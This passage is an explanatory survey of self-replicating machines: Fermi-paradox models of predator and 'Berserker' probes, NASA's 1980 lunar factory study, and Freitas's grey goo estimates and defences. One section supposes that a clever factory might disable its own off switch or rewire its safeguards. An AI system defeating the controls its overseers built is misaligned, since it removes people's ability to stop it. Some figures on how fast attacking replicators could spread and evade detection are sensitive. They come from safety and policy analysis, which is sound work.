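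How long self-replicating probes would take to evolve matters more than whether they could. A probe doesn't have to copy itself perfectly, only well enough to finish its job. Freitas estimated that significant evolution would take a billion years, a hundred times longer than he allowed for exploring the Galaxy.

Forgan, an astronomer at the University of St Andrews, modelled what would happen if predators did appear. He scattered 500 stars through a ring between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the Galaxy and joined them with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every star. At each star he applied the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. With R for the number of prey probes and P for the number of predators, both in thousands, they are:

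dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP − outflow + inflow

dP/dt = cRP − mP − outflow + inflow

The prey multiply at a rate b until they approach K, the largest number that the star's resources can support. Predators consume them at a rate that depends on how many of each there are, multiply as they feed, and die off at a rate m. Time is in millions of years. Probes travel only along the links of the tree. The flow of prey from star i to star j is

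o · v · Rᵢ / Dᵢⱼ

where o is a fixed rate of departure, v is the probes' speed and Dᵢⱼ is the distance. Predators follow the same rule. No probes move on from a newly reached star until the first arrivals have had time to make the next journey.

If no probes move between stars, the populations at each one settle at

R = m/c and P = (b/a)(1 − R/K)

With Forgan's values (b = 0.6, a = 1.333, c = m = 1 and K = 20), this gives about 1,000 prey and 430 predators at a star that could support 20,000 prey. The predators keep the prey to a twentieth of that number, but 500 such stars would still have half a million prey probes in total.

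Forgan found a similar balance when he connected the stars. When he cut the rate of departure from a thousandth to a billionth, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the final totals were nearly the same. When he let the prey's growth rate differ from star to star, between 0.5 and 2, the populations kept oscillating, with a main period of about nine million years. He also varied K between 5 and 30 and, in a separate run, the rate of departure by a factor of ten. These changes altered the timing of the oscillations, and at one star the prey population rose and fell over about 100 million years. Large numbers of prey survived in every run, so Forgan concluded that predation is at best a weak solution to the Fermi paradox.

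Forgan showed that predators needn't clear the Galaxy, but he didn't rule out that they could. He kept a, c and m fixed in all the network runs, and these have the most influence on how few machines are left. If predators were much more efficient, with a and c a thousand times larger, the same formulas would give about one prey probe per star and even fewer predators. The equations are unreliable at such low numbers, because they allow half a probe to survive and reproduce. But a single probe in the Solar System could easily have escaped our notice.

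*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) criticises some of Forgan's assumptions and uses a different model, but also concludes that predators can't resolve the paradox. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) had already reached the same conclusion with a geometric argument. The original probes spread outward at full speed and stop only to reproduce. A mutant starts later, from one point, and must also stop to reproduce, so the region its descendants occupy is always smaller. Predators that skipped some stops might overtake the prey in one direction, but not in all directions at once. This proof assumes infinite space. In a real galaxy the prey eventually reach the edge and the predators can catch up, but by then the prey would already have visited us.

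The predators also seem unlikely to starve. They descend from machines that could mine asteroids, and unless the mutation removed that ability, they could return to mining when the prey ran out. The Solar System would then contain predators instead of prey, and we haven't found those either.

### Probes that kill civilizations

David Brin, an astronomer and science-fiction writer, catalogued explanations for the absence of aliens in a 1983 paper. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of the paper, lists his "deadly probes" among the things that might determine how long a technological civilization lasts. Friendly robots that sought out and helped other species would make civilizations last longer, which would make the silence harder to explain. But if even one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic, it might instead send probes that would destroy each new civilization shortly after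 it discovered radio.

Brin considered this explanation consistent with all the facts. It doesn't require life to be rare or aliens to stay at home. It also meets Hart's demand for an explanation that covers every civilization at every time. Civilizations can have different motives, because the probes would destroy them all and keep operating after their makers had gone.

If each civilization has a probability q of releasing such probes, the chance that at least one of N civilizations does so is

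1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q at one in 10,000, this is 63 per cent for 10,000 civilizations and 99.3 per cent for 50,000.

A single release of hostile probes is enough only if nobody else has already filled the Galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg note that the first civilizations to expand can take far more territory than later ones. If peaceful launches are much more common than hostile ones, and peaceful probes can defend what they hold, hostile probes will usually arrive too late. But peaceful probes would then fill the Galaxy, as Tipler expected, and nobody has found any. The Berserker hypothesis therefore works best if hardly anyone launches peaceful replicators.

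In a popular essay, *Xenology: The Science of Asking Who's Out There* (unrelated to Freitas's book), Brin traced the idea of deadly probes to both physics and science fiction, and named Saberhagen's Berserkers as something a civilization might release by accident. He also described a variant by Benford, in which a paranoid species deliberately fills the Galaxy with self-replicating probes that listen for new radio traffic, home in on it and destroy the source with powerful bombs. Brin remarked that it is too late to call back our own broadcasts, such as *I Love Lucy*.

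A copying error is much more likely to break a probe than to make it capable of finding and defeating a civilization. Saberhagen's scenario, in which the makers build a weapon on purpose and lose control of it, is easier to imagine. Mutations would have even fewer chances to occur if probes flew directly to distant targets, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, instead of from star to star. Nearly every star would then be within two or three probe generations of the first launch. This weakens every argument that relies on accumulated copying errors, including the Nadjs' cannibals, but not Benford's deliberate killers.

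Barrow and Tipler had suggested a motive for such machines. Biologists have a principle that two species can't occupy the same niche in the same territory, and a species that lives in space colonies can use the resources of a whole solar system. If it regarded other intelligent beings as non-people, it might decide to destroy them before they became rivals. Tipler used this as another reason to expect probes, and therefore to take their absence seriously.

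### Why are we still here?

Killer machines that reach every star should have reached ours. Armstrong and Sandberg make a more cautious argument than popular accounts of the Berserker hypothesis credit them with. According to those accounts, they showed that even slowly replicating probes would very likely have destroyed us already, but their argument does not involve slow replication.

Armstrong and Sandberg studied travel between galaxies. They calculated that a civilization could take Mercury apart in about 31 years to build solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's energy would then be enough to launch 30-gram replicators, with rockets to slow them down, to every galaxy within reach. They also calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from more than 2.5 million galaxies.

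They gave deadly probes only a few sentences. Because putting probes everywhere takes so few resources, the probes would miss very few civilizations, and those few would probably exist at remote times or in peculiar places. We are still here and our location isn't special, so they judged the explanation "weakened", though they didn't say it was refuted.

Our survival is weak evidence against Berserkers, because only survivors can ask the question. Kipping's 2026 analysis of infections, a category that would include Berserkers, has the same problem. When and where we live is stronger evidence. If killers had been spreading for billions of years, most civilizations that escaped them should have lived early, but we are fairly late. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that three quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

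The force of the objection also depends on what triggers an attack. Saberhagen's machines destroy all life, so they would have had some three billion years to attack Earth, while probes that wait for radio would have had only about a century. If a probe d light-years away travels at a tenth of the speed of light, our signals take d years to reach it and the probe takes another 10d years to get here, so only a probe within about nine light-years could have arrived by now. For a probe travelling near the speed of light, the limit is only 50 light-years.

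The objection therefore doesn't rule out radio-triggered probes if they are thinly spread. But probes that copy themselves at every star would leave one in the Solar System, where it would pick up our broadcasts within hours. If a probe is here, it must be very slow to act, broken, or waiting for something other than radio.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a possibility of the last kind, which they think their results hardly affect. An early civilization might have placed probes throughout the region to stop anyone else from building probes. We haven't built any, so we wouldn't have triggered them. But a later trigger makes the silence harder to explain. Civilizations that are safe until they build a replicator could broadcast for thousands of years first, and we might expect to hear some of them. The probes might also suppress broadcasts, but then they should have reacted to ours.

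A signal from a civilization that had used radio for thousands of years would be strong evidence against killer machines that respond to radio. A thorough search of the Solar System that found no dormant machine would rule out a guard at every star, though not a sparse network. The continued absence of an attack is also evidence, but it builds slowly. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, each further century without an attack extends the distance within which we can rule them out by only nine light-years, so ruling them out within 1,000 light-years would take 11,000 years of broadcasting.

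## Could self-copying machines run out of control on Earth?

Engineers planning self-copying factories had to consider the danger to people on Earth. A team at a 1980 NASA summer study designed such a factory for the Moon, and Robert Freitas, whose REPRO paper came out that July, co-edited the results. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, explain that the Moon has useful minerals and no inhabitants to compete with. On Earth, a compact machine that copied itself freely might compete with people for space and energy, or smother them in its waste.

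The physicist Freeman Dyson had already raised this worry in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle mention. He imagined an "egg" machine that would grow into an industrial complex and could build cities or raise chickens. Dyson said that such technology, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

### A factory on the Moon

The lunar factory starts from a 100-tonne seed. Robots melt the soil into a basalt floor 120 metres across and set up refineries, workshops and assembly lines under a roof of solar cells. Other robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the edge for raw material, and the factory grows outward as a disc.

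Freitas and Zachary (1981) chose a 100-tonne seed partly because about four Apollo missions could have landed that much. The seed needed two refineries, each only slightly larger than the smallest practical one, which weighs about a tonne, so a much smaller seed would have been difficult. The 100-tonne seed would build its own weight in machinery every year, about 50 times as fast as REPRO's seed. They picked this speed as a trial value and described the whole design as a proof of principle.

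If every seed builds its own copy, and the first year goes on setting up, the time T in years to reach N seeds is

T = 1 + log₂N

After ten years, there are 512 seeds' worth of factory, which can produce 51,000 tonnes a year. But if all the machines work on one copy at a time, N seeds finish the next one in 1/N of a year, and it starts work immediately. The time is then

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

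Annual output passes a million tonnes after ten years and reaches about 4 billion tonnes after 18 years, a level that Freitas and Zachary compared with the annual industrial output of all humanity.

The NASA team suggested two ways to stop such a factory. Its instructions could include a counter that ends copying after a set number of generations, or people on Earth could send a signal that cuts the power. Cutting the power should be easier with machines than with living things, because a factory has a central power plant, while every living cell produces its own energy. Machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes would be harder to control, since there might soon be too many to deal with. The team considered controlling these with predator machines, or designing them to stop reproducing when crowded. It thought a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing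 population if they destroyed machines much faster than the machines could copy themselves, but only if the predators started while the population was still small.

A clever enough factory might also disable its own off switch. The team thought this would require at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. They didn't know whether the four together would be enough. Wiring the rules permanently into the machine might not help, because a machine that can repair itself can also rewire itself. The list is less reassuring now because automatic programming, a research goal in 1980, has become routine.

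People might also remove the safeguards. The team considered selling a "mule", a factory that could make goods but lacked some part or program it needed to reproduce. The team expected a black market in kits that would let the factory reproduce.

### Drexler's bottle

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described much smaller replicators, called assemblers, that would build things atom by atom. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he estimated that an assembler able to copy itself would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to leave a margin. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

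Drexler imagined one of these replicators floating in a bottle of chemicals. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies make copies too, so the population doubles 36 times:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

These 69 billion machines would weigh little more than a milligram if they were mostly carbon. After 30 hours, at the same rate of copying, they would weigh as much as all life on Earth.

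The calculation assumes that every copy always has what it needs, as it would in the bottle, where the right chemicals are within reach. Outside the bottle, a replicator would have to break down whatever it found, extract enough of the scarcer elements, get energy, travel to the next supply and get rid of its waste heat. Drexler nevertheless thought that a replicator could manage this. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his warning that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust in days. This scenario is known as grey goo, although Drexler noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey. Others, including the chemist Richard Smalley in 2001, doubted that assemblers were possible at all.

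Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought such fears to a much wider public with "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He proposed that humanity "relinquish" dangerous lines of research, including nanotechnology. According to *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), the essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research.

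### How fast could it spread?

Freitas wrote his paper the same month and cited Joy's essay first among the discussions that had made a serious analysis necessary. He renamed the scenario global ecophagy, meaning the consumption of the world's ecosystems. The programmer Hal Finney (2000) had several concerns about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate "too often about generalities".

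The simplest replicator that Freitas thought could eat living matter would have about 70 million atoms and would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. With unlimited supplies and no other obstacles, its descendants would consume the biosphere in a little over two hours. Freitas then looked at what would slow them down.

Rock isn't much use to carbon-based replicators, because living matter contains about 700 times as much carbon by weight and also supplies energy. But the machines also need other elements. Judging by existing designs, a shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a better design might need less sulphur.

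Replicators also have to reach their food. Wind blowing at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread them over the Earth from a single site, but only 40 minutes if somebody had scattered them at a million evenly spaced sites. Distance is therefore a useful defence against an accident, but it gives almost no protection against a well-organised attack.

Waste heat slows both. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules, and worked out how hot the Earth would become during the last doubling, when the machines consume the second half of the biosphere. In equilibrium, the planet radiates as much power as it receives:

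P + E/t = 4πR²εσT⁴

P is the power of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, E is the heat from the last doubling and t is how long that doubling takes. On the right, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well its surface radiates heat, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and T is the average surface temperature. Faster machines make t smaller and the planet hotter. To stay below the boiling point of water, the last doubling must take about 12 days. To warm the Earth by only 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, it must take about 20 months.

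Faster replicators would give off more heat and so be easier to detect. Machines that could copy themselves in 100 seconds would reach a heat limit after consuming only a tiny fraction of the biosphere, and would then have to slow down or become detectable. Very slow machines might be hard to detect by their heat, but plants could regrow as fast as the machines consumed them. Freitas estimated that the minimum rate needed to outpace this regrowth was between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass a year.

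But his figure of 20 months is too long. Building a kilogram of machine takes 100 megajoules, but his results correspond to using 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere. Carbon makes up only 23 per cent of living matter, so the machines could weigh at most about a quarter as much as the life they consumed, and the last doubling would build only half of them. That doubling would therefore release a little over a ninth of the heat and take about two months. The heat limit also slows some earlier doublings, which would take another two months. Fast replicators would still be hot, but the world would have about four months to respond to slow ones.

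The calculation also depends on how much energy the machines waste. Drexler had suggested that assembly might in theory release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas calculated that the machines could then complete their last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the Earth's water. But he knew of no design that could come close to this efficiency, and he thought machines able to digest every kind of living matter would be especially wasteful.

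### Dust, plankton and lichen

Replicators could also multiply on something other than life and attack it later, or simply cut off its sunlight. Freitas considered three versions of this:

| Scenario | Material and energy | Speed | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey plankton | Methane and carbon dioxide in the sea | Not calculated for the whole ocean | Warmer water near the seabed once there are about 20,000 tonnes of machines |
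| Grey dust | Carbon dioxide in the air, and sunlight | Blocks the Sun in two days | Sunlight dims by 1 per cent |
| Grey lichen | Rock and sunlight | Equals the mass of all life in 2.6 years | Machines turn up in soil samples |

Grey dust gives the least warning, with only three and a half hours between the first 1 per cent of dimming and a completely covered sky. Freitas thought that better dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but at the same growth rate this would still give only about 14 hours. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of defensive machines from each of a million sites, with fine nets to filter the air. One sweep would take about a day, so the sky would probably go dark first. Growth slows once the machines shade one another, so the defenders might then catch up, but only if they had built the nets in advance.

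In the fourth scenario, somebody designs the machines to kill. They multiply quietly until there are enough of them, then stop copying and attack. Freitas returned to the NASA team's idea of predators here, but preferred ones that couldn't reproduce. To hold a population of replicators constant, the defenders need a total mass of at least

(time to destroy one replicator ÷ time to copy one) × mass of the replicators

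If destroying a machine takes a tenth as long as copying it, the defenders need only a tenth of the machines' mass. But they have to find the machines first. Checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take around 10²¹ microscopic monitors, with a total volume of only 1,000 cubic metres.

Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves without supervision, though computer simulations could continue. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth continuously for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on defences.

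### Accident or attack?

Freitas thought a machine that could eat the biosphere was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He thought it would take a long, deliberate effort or experiments designed to evolve artificial life. Most of the replies to Joy also concerned accidents.

The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave priority to a different risk, the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. It called for immediate research into those effects and for regulation to control people's exposure. This priority made sense for materials already in use, but it does little to settle whether somebody could eventually build a dangerous replicator.

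Chris Phoenix and Drexler dealt with the engineering in their June 2004 paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". As Drexler (2004) summarised it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, systems that don't replicate themselves can manufacture things at the molecular scale more simply and efficiently. A manufacturer therefore has no reason to make a machine that can live and reproduce in the wild. Drexler now called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" from the serious concerns about nanotechnology.

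Keeping self-copying machines out of the production line protects well against a factory accident, but much less against somebody who wants a weapon. The Institute of Physics announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), quoted Drexler as accepting that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. Drexler also complained that an Australian newspaper had reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology, and two sentences later as warning that it might produce powerful weapons.

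Another way to prevent accidents is to make replicators that can't survive outside a controlled environment. Freitas and Merkle describe machines that receive their instructions by broadcast, so that copying stops when the signal does, and machines that need an artificial ingredient not found in nature. Engineers call such ingredients "vitamins". In the lunar factory, vitamins were the few per cent of components, such as microchips and ball bearings, that Earth might have to supply. Needing them kept the factory from full closure, but on Earth the same dependence would be a safety feature, because people could stop the copying by withholding the vitamins.

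The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, included both methods in guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped write. The guidelines also recommended encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it completely. A mutant would almost certainly not work, so its line could not evolve. Encryption is much stricter than REPRO's error checking, which was meant to keep the design usable. But a person who knew the design could still build a version without the encryption.

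Freitas and Merkle relied on laws and defences to deal with deliberate misuse. They argued that attempts to block molecular nanotechnology would fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups who might develop protection. Joy objected to Freitas's proposed defences in late 2000. Their views on replicators were closer than this suggests, since Freitas had himself asked for a moratorium on the foraging kind and later supported a legal ban on any that were not inherently safe. The two sides disagreed about how much other research had to stop as well.

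In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a safety study covering self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

### How grey goo differs from a Berserker

Grey goo destroys living things, such as forests, by consuming them for carbon and energy. It doesn't need to recognise them as alive or be designed to kill them. A Berserker seeks out life in order to destroy it, and will attack an inhabited planet even when it can mine everything it needs from a lifeless asteroid nearby.

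Grey goo and Berserkers would require different defences. Grey goo would stop spreading when it ran out of usable material, and people in a sealed colony on the Moon might survive it, but a Berserker would hunt them down. Grey goo also can't leave its planet, so it could explain the silence of the Galaxy only if a separate outbreak destroyed each civilization, whereas a single release of Berserkers might be enough.

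Freitas's deliberately designed killers are more like Saberhagen's machines than grey goo, because they multiply first and then destroy life as a separate task. Grey lichen programmed to attack would be even closer to Saberhagen's machines, since it would multiply on bare rock. Benford's mutated probes, which compete with their makers for raw materials, are more like grey goo.

There is no documented evidence that Saberhagen influenced the idea of grey goo, or of a link between the Berserkers and Joy's essay. The NASA chapter and Freitas's ecophagy paper list neither Saberhagen nor Tipler in their references. The fiction the NASA chapter cites is Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* and James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. Drexler's grey goo passage compares replicators with bacteria, viruses and fruit flies.

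Freitas's work links this question to the engineering of probes. The NASA chapter cites his REPRO paper and his comparison, with Valdes, of probe strategies. The ecophagy paper takes its growth equation and its treatment of scarce elements from the NASA study. To work out how a shortage of sulphur would slow grey goo, Freitas used much the same method he had used to work out how much rock a starship factory must dig for its molybdenum.
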